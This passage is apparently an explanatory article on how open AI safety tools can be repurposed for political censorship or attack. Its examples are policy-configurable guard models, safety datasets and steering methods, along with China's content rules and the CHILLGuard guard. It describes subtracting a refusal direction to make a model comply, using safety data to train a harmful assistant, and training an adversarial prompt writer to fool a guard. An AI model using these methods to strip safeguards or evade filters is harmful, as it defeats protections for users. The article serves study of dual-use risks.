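# Repurposing openly released AI safety tools for censorship or attack

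## What open safety tools are and how they can be turned to other ends

Open AI safety tools are programs, datasets and published methods that companies and researchers give away so that other people can make language models safer. Language models are the AI systems that produce the replies in chat services such as ChatGPT. Some tools block requests for harmful help. Others test how a model handles such requests, or change its behaviour by altering its internal workings. Most are dual-use, meaning they also work for people with quite different aims. A filter that catches bomb-making instructions can, with other settings, catch criticism of a president, and an attacker can practise with a collection of dangerous requests made for testing.

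Computer security specialists have had a version of this argument for decades, because the programs that defenders use to find weak points in a network also help intruders. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) treats open AI safety tools as a continuation of that debate. It quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which reported a general consensus among security specialists that the benefit to defenders outweighs the harm, since many adversaries will obtain the tools anyway.

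That reasoning concerns intruders, but Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, worry about the government or company that already controls the service. They call the methods of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, "purpose-agnostic tools" because the techniques don't determine whose intentions those are. A principal is the person, company or state whose instructions and values a model or tool serves. A tool is principal-neutral if it works equally well for any principal.

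### Where refusals come from

A chat model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple units arranged in layers, each layer passing numbers to the next. The strength of each connection between units is called a weight. Together, the weights hold what the model has learned, and they stay fixed once training ends. The numbers that pass through the layers as the model processes a text are called activations, and they change with every word.

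The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In the first, pre-training, developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights when it makes mistakes, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been specifically trained to refuse requests. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025) explains that it used base models to generate unsafe answers for training a filter, because safety-trained models rarely produce them.

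Refusals mostly come from the second stage, post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers, ask people to rate its attempts, and reward the kind of answer the raters preferred. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to a working recipe for explosives, the model learns to refuse. Developers also write jailbreaks, which are trick prompts meant to get past the refusals, and train the model to resist them. Some companies replace much of the human rating with a written set of principles. Either way, a refusal is a learned tendency that follows the preferences of whoever chose the raters or wrote the principles.

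### Guard models

In addition to the chat model, developers use a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or replies as allowed or not allowed. It can check the user's prompt before the chat model receives it and the reply before the user sees it. The written rules or list of categories it applies are called its policy.

Judging a user's question is different from judging the reply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which describes a guard model from Meta, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America. The question is safe, but a reply that advises stealing one from a zoo is unsafe, and the guard should classify it as criminal planning. The model can do both checks with a small change in the wording of its instructions. It receives the policy, the conversation, a note on which side to judge and the required format for the verdict. It then outputs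 "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the verdict is "unsafe", lists the codes of the violated categories.

Meta's team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, trained the model on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. In some training examples, the team deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the correct verdict to "safe". This matters for repurposing because it taught the guard to judge a message by the categories in the policy it is given, so a violent message passes if the policy has no entry for violence. A policy-configurable guard model is one that takes its policy as an input, so the rules can change without retraining.

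*Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of defences, lists the operator's other main choices: whether to filter prompts, responses or both, which risk categories to switch on, how high a score must be before the filter blocks something, and what the user sees instead. Running such a filter doesn't require a large machine. The Qwen Team's guards have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and in the experiments of *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a lightweight classifier performed about as well as a far larger guard that generated written reasoning before each verdict.

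Researchers usually grade guard models with two numbers. Suppose that 1,000 messages include 100 violations, and that a guard flags 120 messages, of which 80 are violations and 40 are acceptable. It has caught 80 of the 100 violations, so its recall is 0.80. Of its 120 flags 80 were right, so its precision is 0.67. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

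Many papers use a scale from 0 to 100, on which this is 73. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the guard flags, here 40 out of 900, or 4.4%.

A guard can have a low false positive rate and still have a poor F1 score. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages break the rules and the guard has the same error rates as before, it catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 44 others, and its F1 score drops to about 26. A guard tested on a set with many violations will therefore score higher than it would on mostly harmless traffic.

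The F1 score also depends on whose labels count as correct. The Qwen Team's guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as a violation (strict mode) or let through (loose mode). On Aegis, a public set of English prompts, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, another such set, loose mode scored higher, with 82.8 against 68.9 for strict mode. This is probably because the makers of safety datasets work from conflicting policies, an explanation the Qwen Team itself raises. Since an F1 score measures agreement with whatever rules were used to label the data, it could measure agreement with a censor's rules equally well.

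### Safety datasets and tools for looking inside

A safety dataset is a collection of harmful requests, labelled answers or preference pairs (two answers to the same request, with the better one marked) that people use to train or test safeguards. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) found 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 112 are meant only for evaluating models, and 6 consist of good conversations written for training. Many of the datasets come from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. *SafetyPrompts* also counted 13 datasets since August 2023 that were built specifically to draw unsafe answers out of models trained to refuse.

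Open safety tools can show where a model's defences fail, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a cybersecurity test, acknowledges that malicious actors could use it to study where models stop helping and to try out jailbreaks, though it describes this as unlikely.

Interpretability tools work on a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them and estimates whether, say, the model is about to produce something harmful. Sparse autoencoders break the activations down into features that a person can often name. François and colleagues mention them in connection with the public collection Gemma Scope. Activation steering alters the activations to change the model's behaviour while it runs, usually with a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal states that the user adds or subtracts to strengthen or weaken a trait.

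A probe produces a score, and its operator decides how to use it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes the main use of its safety probes as harm reduction, in which the system produces several candidate answers and the probe helps pick the safest. The paper contrasts this with surveillance. That is a fair description of what was built, but the probe would produce the same scores for an operator who wanted to log which users bring up a subject.

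### What open release allows

Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, which outsiders normally get by downloading the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The common label "open source" is inaccurate for most of these models because their releases leave out the training data and code. Customers can instead use a model through a company's servers, where they send and receive text and the weights stay with the company.

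A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, close accounts and quickly replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies of a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved the file can still use it, alter it and pass it on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional" for this reason, and adds that the developer also can no longer see what people do with the model.

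The difference between open and hosted models is smaller in practice than in theory. Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards too, if the company lets them fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). A developer can also release a model in stages, giving vetted testers access first and publishing the weights later.

All of this applies to the safety tools themselves. An open guard model is a file of weights, a dataset is usually a file of text, and a published method is a description that any competent programmer can follow. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds a chat model can easily switch off a filter that sits outside it. A guard model therefore restrains only the people who reach the chat model through somebody else's server. This is a serious weakness for the developer of an open-weight model, but it hardly matters to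 a state or company that runs the chat service, because its users don't have access to the files.

### Moderation, censorship and attack

Moderation means that whoever runs a service enforces content rules to prevent harm. Ball and Hackemann use a dictionary definition of censorship, in which an authority limits the ideas that people may express and keeps communications from the public because they contain or support certain ideas. They treat manipulation, which means slanting answers to influence opinion, as a separate danger. An attack is an attempt to get harmful output from a model despite its safeguards, either by wording a prompt to evade them or by altering the model to remove them.

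Moderation and censorship use the same tools, and people dispute where one becomes the other. Ball and Hackemann concede that societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins. They propose a narrow test with two criteria, either of which makes an application misuse. The first is that it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information. The second is that it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision. Critics applying the first criterion can at least cite a text. The second is looser because users of almost any commercial chatbot have little say over its rules, so the result depends largely on what counts as a private interest. Ball and Hackemann also describe a libertarian view that would allow much less moderation. It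 holds that nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every Word document for harmful content, so perhaps adults should get the information they ask a chatbot for.

One category in the Qwen Team's policy shows how little the wording of a rule can settle what it prohibits. "Politically Sensitive Topics" includes deliberate and demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that risk deceiving or harming the public. A social network in a democracy could have the same rule against misinformation. But where the authorities decide what is true about a historical event, the rule could also cover an accurate account of it.

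### Three forms of repurposing

The simplest way to repurpose a safety tool is to change the rules it enforces without modifying the tool itself. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard model that applies whatever written policy it receives, so an operator could give it a list of forbidden opinions.

Another way to repurpose a tool is to reverse its effect, which is possible wherever the tool changes a quantity that can go up or down. For example, a model's refusal direction is the direction in its internal states that tracks whether it will refuse a request. Someone who has located it can add it to make the model refuse or subtract it to make the model comply.

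The last way to repurpose a safety tool is to use its data for the opposite aim. *BeaverTails* (2023) presents a dataset of answers ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness, and acknowledges that someone could in theory use the same rankings to train a harmful assistant.

The forms differ in the access, skill and computing power they require. Ball and Hackemann rate controls applied while a model runs as easy to change and needing little computing power, but superficial, since the underlying model keeps its knowledge and tendencies. Anyone who operates a policy-configurable guard can rewrite its rules in an afternoon. Reversing a steering method requires some skill and access to the model's activations, which in most cases means access to its weights. Repurposing a dataset requires a training run, which Ball and Hackemann rate as moderate to high in cost, and the result lasts longer because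 it changes the weights. The forms can also overlap. For example, a censor who relabels a safety dataset and retrains a guard on it both reuses the data and changes the guard's rules.

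## Guard models that enforce whatever policy they are given

Operators used to have to retrain a filter to enforce new rules. Reviewers sorted thousands of posts into acceptable and unacceptable under a written policy, and a classifier learned to reproduce their decisions. As OpenAI points out, such a classifier is never given the policy itself. It learns whatever the flagged examples have in common, so a policy change requires newly labeled examples.

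Each time a policy-configurable guard model runs, the operator sends it a policy and a message to judge. The model writes out reasoning that compares the message with the policy, then gives a label. The operator decides what their software does with that label. It might hide the message, pass it to a human reviewer, add a note to the author's file or do nothing. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* shows that the model needs little setup. The policy becomes the system message (the standing instructions that a model receives before any other text), and the reply ends with VIOLATION or SAFE.

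### One post under two policies

Suppose somebody posts this on a local forum: "Governor Marsh took the bridge money and everyone here knows it. Meet outside the town hall on Saturday at noon, and bring your neighbours." The forum's operator could judge it under either of two policies. Each policy lists what violates it and what is safe, as recommended in *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of notes on using OpenAI's model.

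| | Violence policy | Public-order policy |
|---|---|---|
| Violates | Threats of physical harm, praise for attacks, calls to bring weapons | Accusing an official of a crime, inviting people to gather in protest against an official |
| Safe | Anger, accusations, calls for peaceful protest | Official announcements, praise or neutral mentions of officials |
| Correct label | Safe | Violation |
| Reason | The post threatens nobody and mentions no weapons | The first sentence accuses the governor of theft and the second calls people to a gathering |

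Both columns use the same post, model weights and surrounding software. The operator changed only a few lines of text, which required no labelled examples or technical skill. The labels shown are the ones the policy wording calls for, and a real model would sometimes get them wrong.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an open-weight model in two sizes. According to OpenAI, the larger has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them at a time, and fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip. The smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion at a time. OpenAI made both by further training gpt-oss, its open-weight chat model, to apply policies. A month earlier, *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) had presented open guard models that also judge text by rules the user writes.

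The training method comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses on its own products. OpenAI gave the model policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its labels matched those of human experts. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. OpenAI wanted the model to learn how to get from a policy to a judgment, so that it could also apply policies it had never seen.

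OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested this by having the model label each message under several policies at once. A message counted as correct only if every label was right, so a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score only about 47%. The table shows the results along with F1 scores on two older collections, ToxicChat and one that OpenAI released in 2022. The last two models in the table are the original gpt-oss models, and gpt-5-thinking was one of OpenAI's main reasoning models at the time.

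| Model | Several policies at once (% correct) | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The extra training added 12 to 14 points on the test with several policies, but only about 3 to 4 points on the older collections. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but it suggests that the original models could already recognise ordinary harmful content fairly well. The training seems mainly to have made them better at applying whichever rules they received, which is the skill a censor would want.

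OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. A state with a large archive of posts that its censors have removed might therefore do better to train a classifier, at least for subjects that don't change from year to year. gpt-oss-safeguard has the advantage on new subjects, because it can work from a written policy before anyone has labelled examples.

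The second limit is that the model is slow and needs a lot of computing power, which makes it hard to run on everything people post. OpenAI has the same problem with Safety Reasoner. In some of its recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all the computing power. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth examining, and in some cases shows the user the output before the reasoning has finished.

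In March 2026, OpenAI also published rules for the model that developers can paste in unchanged (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Nothing technical would stop a ministry from circulating its own rules in the same format.

### OpenGuardrails and SingGuard

In *OpenGuardrails*, Wang and Li (2025) describe a system in which every request to the guard can carry its own settings, including which categories count as unsafe and how sensitive the filter should be. They suggest that a creative-writing site might switch off the political filter to protect artistic freedom, but an operator can also use this setting to switch the filter on. They list three political categories for the model. They rate general political topics as low risk and the other two categories as high risk, one covering subversion, separatism and threats to national security, and the other covering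 insults to national leaders, the flag, the emblem or the anthem.

The sensitivity setting uses the model's raw scores for the first word of its answer, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". If the scores are z_safe and z_unsafe, the probability that the content is unsafe is

p = exp(z_unsafe) ÷ (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

and the guard flags the content if p is at least as high as a threshold that the operator chooses between 0 and 1. A post with p = 0.4 passes when the threshold is 0.5 and fails when it is 0.3. An operator could lower the threshold in the week before an election and raise it again afterwards. Since the settings travel with each request, the operator could also apply stricter ones to particular accounts, such as those of journalists.

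In practice, companies seem to start with less contentious categories. In Help Net Security's *OpenGuardrails*, the chief executive of OpenGuardrails says that each new deployment begins with a trial week covering only high-risk categories such as self-harm or violence.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, combines both approaches in SingGuard, a guard model for text and images from June 2026. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, supply a default policy that the operator can cut down, extend or replace. Its section on politically sensitive content has five parts:

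- political rumours, including distorted claims about institutions, policies, politicians or elections
- subversive advocacy, meaning advocacy or plans aimed at fundamentally changing or overthrowing an existing political system
- incitement of division and unrest, which includes illegal assemblies and protests
- distortion of sensitive historical events
- attacks on political figures, including insults, defamation and malicious caricature

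Some of this would be uncontroversial in most countries, such as the ban on personal threats against officials that also appears in the last part. But the defaults could also cover a peaceful campaign for a new constitution, which aims to fundamentally change a political system, and the unkind caricatures of politicians that newspapers print every day. The model might well flag the post about Governor Marsh as a violation even if the operator wrote no rules.

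SingGuard's developers trained it to be principal-neutral, obeying whatever policy it is given. They showed it the same content under the full policy, part of the policy, or a single rule that might be unrelated to the content, and worked out the correct label for each case. They also edited rules to widen them or add exemptions. The model had to learn to label content safe if its risk fell outside the current policy, and to apply newly added bans at once.

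Training made SingGuard better at enforcing new rules but no better at allowing content that no rule prohibits. In the developers' test, 500 items were harmless under the default policy but broke a rule that the operator had just added. SingGuard caught 57% of them in its slow mode, which checks the rules one by one, compared with 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. Another 500 items would normally count as unsafe, but no rule in the current policy covered them. SingGuard correctly allowed 72% of these, compared with 74% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

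### How well guards follow unfamiliar rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), an independent test by researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard handles long rulebooks poorly. The researchers wrote 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The first policy is a plain list of about 16 rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms that could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each conversation breaks about six rules on average, and the guard must identify all of them and no others.

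The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did this in 38.6% of cases with the plain list, 2.0% with exceptions and 0.2% with invented terms. GPT-5.5, a much more capable general model, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. When gpt-oss-safeguard received one rule at a time, along with any exceptions to it, its scores rose to 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0%. The model seems to handle most ordinary rules but to make mistakes when it has to combine many of them.

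These figures probably understate how useful the model would be to a censor, who needs to know that a post breaks a rule but seldom needs to know every rule it breaks. A censor can also write short policies or check each rule separately, which takes more computation.

*SafePyramid* also found, more importantly for political speech, that models often matched keywords without checking who was making a claim or whether the text endorsed or denied it. Even GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a quoted or negated statement as if the chatbot had made it. A guard with this fault, enforcing a public-order policy, would flag a news report about an illegal protest as well as a call to join it.

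*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each of 4,000 posts under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. Gemma 4, an open-weight general model with no special training as a guard, reached an F1 score of 0.52 when given the full written policy and tested on a random sample of 1,000 posts, of which people judged 2.7% unsafe. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22.

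A Llama Guard model did much worse, scoring 0.14 against 0.44 for the general model Meta had built it from, and giving it the full policy did not close the gap. Meta originally designed the guard to judge by the categories it receives, but training on a fixed idea of harm can apparently make a guard harder to redirect, even if its instructions have room for new rules. The test used social network posts with images, which are quite different from the chatbot conversations Llama Guard was made for.

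None of these experiments measured political censorship, and no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well a policy-configurable guard enforces rules for political control. SingGuard's own benchmark comes closest because it includes political items, but its headline scores combine them with items about sex, crime and other subjects. None of *SafePyramid*'s ten domains, which include defamation and content moderation, is about protecting a government from criticism.

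*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested guard models on politically sensitive prompts. It erased the concept "political" from the models' internal states to see whether their classifications depended on it. One guard, Prompt-Guard, still classified the prompts as malicious or as jailbreaks much as before, which suggests that their political content had not triggered it. But the guards applied their built-in definition of harm and were not given a political policy to enforce.

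The claim that these models would work for a censor is therefore an inference. They can apply rules on many subjects with moderate accuracy, and nothing in their design treats political rules differently. They also seldom refuse. In *SafePyramid*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard refused 0.5% of cases and the smaller one 4.0%. Those were safety policies, however, and a model might refuse more often when given a rule that openly protects a ruling party, which would be easy to test.

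### Vague rules and coded language

Censorship rules are often vague on purpose, because people who are unsure what is banned tend to avoid anything close to it. Guard models, however, handle vague rules poorly. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and Bai and colleagues warn that ambiguous or conflicting rules can lead to inconsistent judgments.

In the Bluesky experiment, models given only short definitions of each category flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions cut the flagging by roughly half and improved the F1 score by up to 25%. Even with the full policy, Gemma 4 and another open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, often disagreed on whether a post was rude or acceptable. In these cases, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 tended to cite the exceptions to it. Models would probably disagree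 in much the same way when applying a rule against insulting leaders.

Flagging too many harmless posts is a serious fault in a moderation system because users complain or leave, but it may bother a censor less. With the full policy, Gemma 4 caught about 18 of the 27 unsafe posts in the random sample and wrongly flagged about 25 others. A platform that cares about its users would want people to check the flagged posts. A government could delete them all if it would rather lose 25 harmless posts than miss a call to protest, although this would also remove many posts by its own supporters.

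Policy length is another constraint. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* reports that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments, so perhaps 300 to 450 English words) work best, and that results remain reasonable up to about 10,000 tokens. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's full policy and 26,298 in Meta's. A short list of forbidden subjects fits easily, but a code with carefully drawn exceptions may not, which makes the technology somewhat better suited to enforcing blunt rules than fair ones.

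Users who know about a filter also learn to evade it. Chinese internet users, for example, have written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. None of the tests above measures how well a guard detects this kind of code. Bai and colleagues say their benchmark can't keep up with rapidly emerging patterns of abuse, which is a related problem. The guard in *LPG* (2026) infers the user's intent before it looks at any rules, to catch requests that are indirect or disguised as role-play. That should help with hints and irony, but probably not with a code word that is new to the model.

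The operator of a policy-configurable guard can add a new code word to the policy as soon as somebody notices it. OpenAI recommends its model for cases like this, where a harm is changing and the policy has to keep up. People who invent code words to evade the guard would gain less time than they do against a classifier that must be retrained on new examples.

### Other languages and the cost of scale

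Many guards are much weaker outside English, but a censor who works in a major language can already choose one that handles it. Wang and Li compared guards' F1 scores on toxic prompts in many languages. WildGuard, an open guard from 2024, scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic, and NemoGuard fell from 95.4 to 21.1. However, the largest guard from Alibaba's Qwen Team scored about 88 in Arabic and 92 in Russian, and OpenGuardrails scored 99 in both.

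OpenAI hasn't measured how well gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content in languages other than English. Its multilingual tests covered only the models' use as chatbots, answering translated exam questions. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. If its accuracy at applying policies declines similarly, speakers of smaller languages would face more arbitrary filtering, and their posts might also evade the filter more easily.

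A guard model's speed depends on how much it writes before it decides. SingGuard takes 7.28 seconds per item in slow mode and 0.43 seconds when it gives only a verdict. A mixed mode stops early if confidence in the first verdict is high and continues with reasoning if it isn't. This mode takes 0.67 seconds on average, about a tenth of the time slow mode takes, and on the tests with changing policies it was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 74.2% in slow mode.

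The Bluesky figures allow a rough estimate of what it would take to screen a whole network. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with text and images per minute under the full policy, so about 53 copies running continuously could process every post. Leading commercial models would cost much more. Applying the full policy to 4,000 posts cost up to $49 with Google's Gemini 3.5 and up to $63 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At those rates, screening the whole network would cost about $46,000 to $59,000 a day.

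A national platform could have hundreds of times as many posts as Bluesky. Its operator would presumably do what OpenAI does and use a cheap filter to select which posts go to the expensive model. Cost would then limit how thorough the censorship is without preventing it. For a small forum or a company chatbot, the expense hardly matters.

### What the makers say about misuse

OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention that someone might supply a repressive policy. Its technical report considers a different kind of misuse. It tests whether the guard models produce harmful text when people use them as ordinary chatbots, and concludes that the company's earlier worst-case estimates for gpt-oss still hold. The report also warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy. That would make the reasoning unreliable as evidence against the person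 who wrote a post.

OpenAI comes closest to addressing the subject in the *USAGE POLICY* for its gpt-oss models, which also covers gpt-oss-safeguard. In it, OpenAI hopes that people will use the tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically" and requires them to obey applicable law. In a country whose laws mandate censorship, the requirement to obey them conflicts with that hope.

OpenAI's partner in the release was ROOST, an organisation that promotes open tools for online safety. Its founding president, Camille François, is also the lead author of *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* praises the model as "configurable to any policy" and as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Both features help a small platform that doesn't want to depend on OpenAI's rules or goodwill. They would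 also help operators with worse intentions, a risk that the piece doesn't discuss.

ROOST also argues that the model brings transparency because it explains its decisions. This is true for the organisation that runs it, but people whose posts are removed see neither the policy nor the reasoning unless the operator shows them, and OpenAI advises against showing the raw reasoning to general users. A written policy could leak, however, and journalists could read it far more easily than the weights of a trained classifier.

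Wang and Li list fairness and cultural differences among the limitations of OpenGuardrails. To address cultural differences, they propose retraining the model for each region's legal and cultural requirements, which their company offers as a paid service. They don't say whether the company would refuse any requirements. Bai and colleagues list limitations in SingGuard's accuracy and the quality of its training data, and they recommend human review where the stakes are high.

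*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests whether image filters can adapt to different policies, discusses its risks more openly. It names three: people could use the benchmark to find the limits of a moderation system, developers could tune a model too closely to one set of policies, and someone could let a model decide what is safe without human review. Its safeguards include content warnings and terms of acceptable use. Even so, it omits the risk that an operator reviews every decision carefully but enforces a harmful policy.

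## Retraining guard models for political content rules

A company or government whose rules seldom change can build them into a guard model's weights by fine-tuning it on labelled examples. The model can then classify messages without being given a written policy or reasoning first, so checking every message takes little compute.

The best-documented attempts to retrain guard models to enforce political content rules come from China, where national regulations give operators of public chatbots a reason to want such models.

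### The Chinese content rules

The legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They took effect that August and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and research bodies that develop models without offering them to the public are exempt.

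Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national virtues. They must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same article requires them to prevent discrimination, respect trade secrets and privacy, and make their output more accurate. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. Providers must also act against users who break the law with their service, for example by suspending them, and keep records. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment.

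Officials turned these duties into a technical checklist. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a draft from October 2023 already set out 31 risks in five groups. Its author was TC260, a national committee for cybersecurity standards. The final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), sets the standard for the security assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. The current national standard builds on that document. It is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, and it lists these risks:

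| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining national unity, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
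| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical or financial content |

Content moderators anywhere would recognize much of this. Even the first group includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, but three of its eight entries are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. Two others, "false and harmful information" and "other content prohibited by laws", could also cover political speech.

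The standard requires developers to filter banned material out of their training data, screen what users type, and test samples of the model's output. It lists classifiers, which include guard models, as a way to do each of these jobs, and those used for filtering and testing should cover all 31 risks. Providers should also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group, and update it every week.

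Blocking too much also counts against a provider. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in a bank of forbidden ones, but no more than 5% of those in a bank of acceptable ones, which must include questions about China's system, history and heroic martyrs. In another test, at least 90% of the model's unfiltered output must be free of all 31 risks. A guard model can't improve the result of that test, so developers also train the rules into the chat model, as in DeepSeek-R1-Safe. It is unclear how strictly officials apply these requirements. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the stricter parts can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

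### Building CHILLGuard

CHILLGuard, from June 2026, is a guard model for Chinese prompts with a label for each of the 31 risks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, cite the interim measures, the civil code and a set of rules on online content as their basis, and their categories match the national standard's almost word for word. Several of them work at Tsinghua University, which helped draft the standard, along with Alibaba's cloud company and Ant Group.

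The team built CHILLGuard on Qwen3, Alibaba's general open-weight model, and put most of their effort into the training data. They started with 20 keywords for each risk and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to expand these to about 80 per risk, or 2,480 in all. They then used the keywords and their English translations to collect about 480,000 posts and other texts from X, Quora and the Chinese network Weibo.

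The team then turned these texts into prompts that somebody might type into a chatbot. Ordinary chat models often refuse to write harmful prompts, so the team used an uncensored model, meaning an open-weight model altered so that it seldom refuses. The model received five related texts at a time and changed them as little as possible, which produced 59,520 prompts.

The team also obtained 46,742 prompts that real users had sent to services run by "authoritative institutions", which the paper doesn't name. It kept only 3,697 of these as they were and used the rest as raw material for 109,312 rewritten prompts. The rewriting was meant to imitate the ways people evade filters. For political and discriminatory content, the methods included:

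- replacing words with similar-sounding ones or abbreviations, such as "ZF" for *zhengfu*, the Chinese word for government
- commenting on the present through a historical event, proverb or literary figure
- irony and exaggerated praise
- placing an opinion inside an academic discussion
- asking questions that lead readers to a forbidden conclusion by themselves

A guard trained on such examples should be much harder to evade than a keyword list. But satirists, historians and teachers use most of these techniques too. The team included harmless rewrites but made them by plainer methods, such as changing the tense or adding details. The guard may therefore have learned to treat irony and allusion as signs of harm in themselves. The test set would not expose this fault, because the team built it the same way.

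The team labelled each prompt safe or unsafe by majority vote among four Chinese models: Qwen3, GLM-4.7, InternVL3.5 and Yi-1.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 broke ties and assigned each unsafe prompt to one of the 31 categories. Three people experienced in checking Chinese internet content then labelled a sample of 1,000 prompts, and the models' labels matched theirs in 86.4% of cases. Most disagreements were over obscure or heavily disguised prompts, where a mistake is most likely to affect satire or allusion.

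The final training set has 405,007 samples, about 70% of them from two existing open projects. The Chinese part of PolyGuard, a safety dataset and guard for 17 languages, supplied 213,315, of which 84% are harmless prompts. The data behind Wang and Li's OpenGuardrails supplied another 70,908. The guard probably learned more about Chinese political rules from the new material than from this reused data.

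### Training the guard against a prompt writer

The team trained CHILLGuard in rounds against a second model, an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which tried to write prompts that the guard would mislabel. The second model wrote four new versions of each training prompt, and the team retrained the guard on the enlarged set. The team then used the versions that had fooled the guard to improve the second model.

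For this they adapted a common method called direct preference optimisation. Each training pair contains a chosen text, here a rewrite that fooled the guard, and a rejected text, which the guard labelled correctly. The method measures how far training has changed the writer's tendency to produce a text y:

r(y) = log(probability of y now ÷ probability of y before training)

It then reduces this loss:

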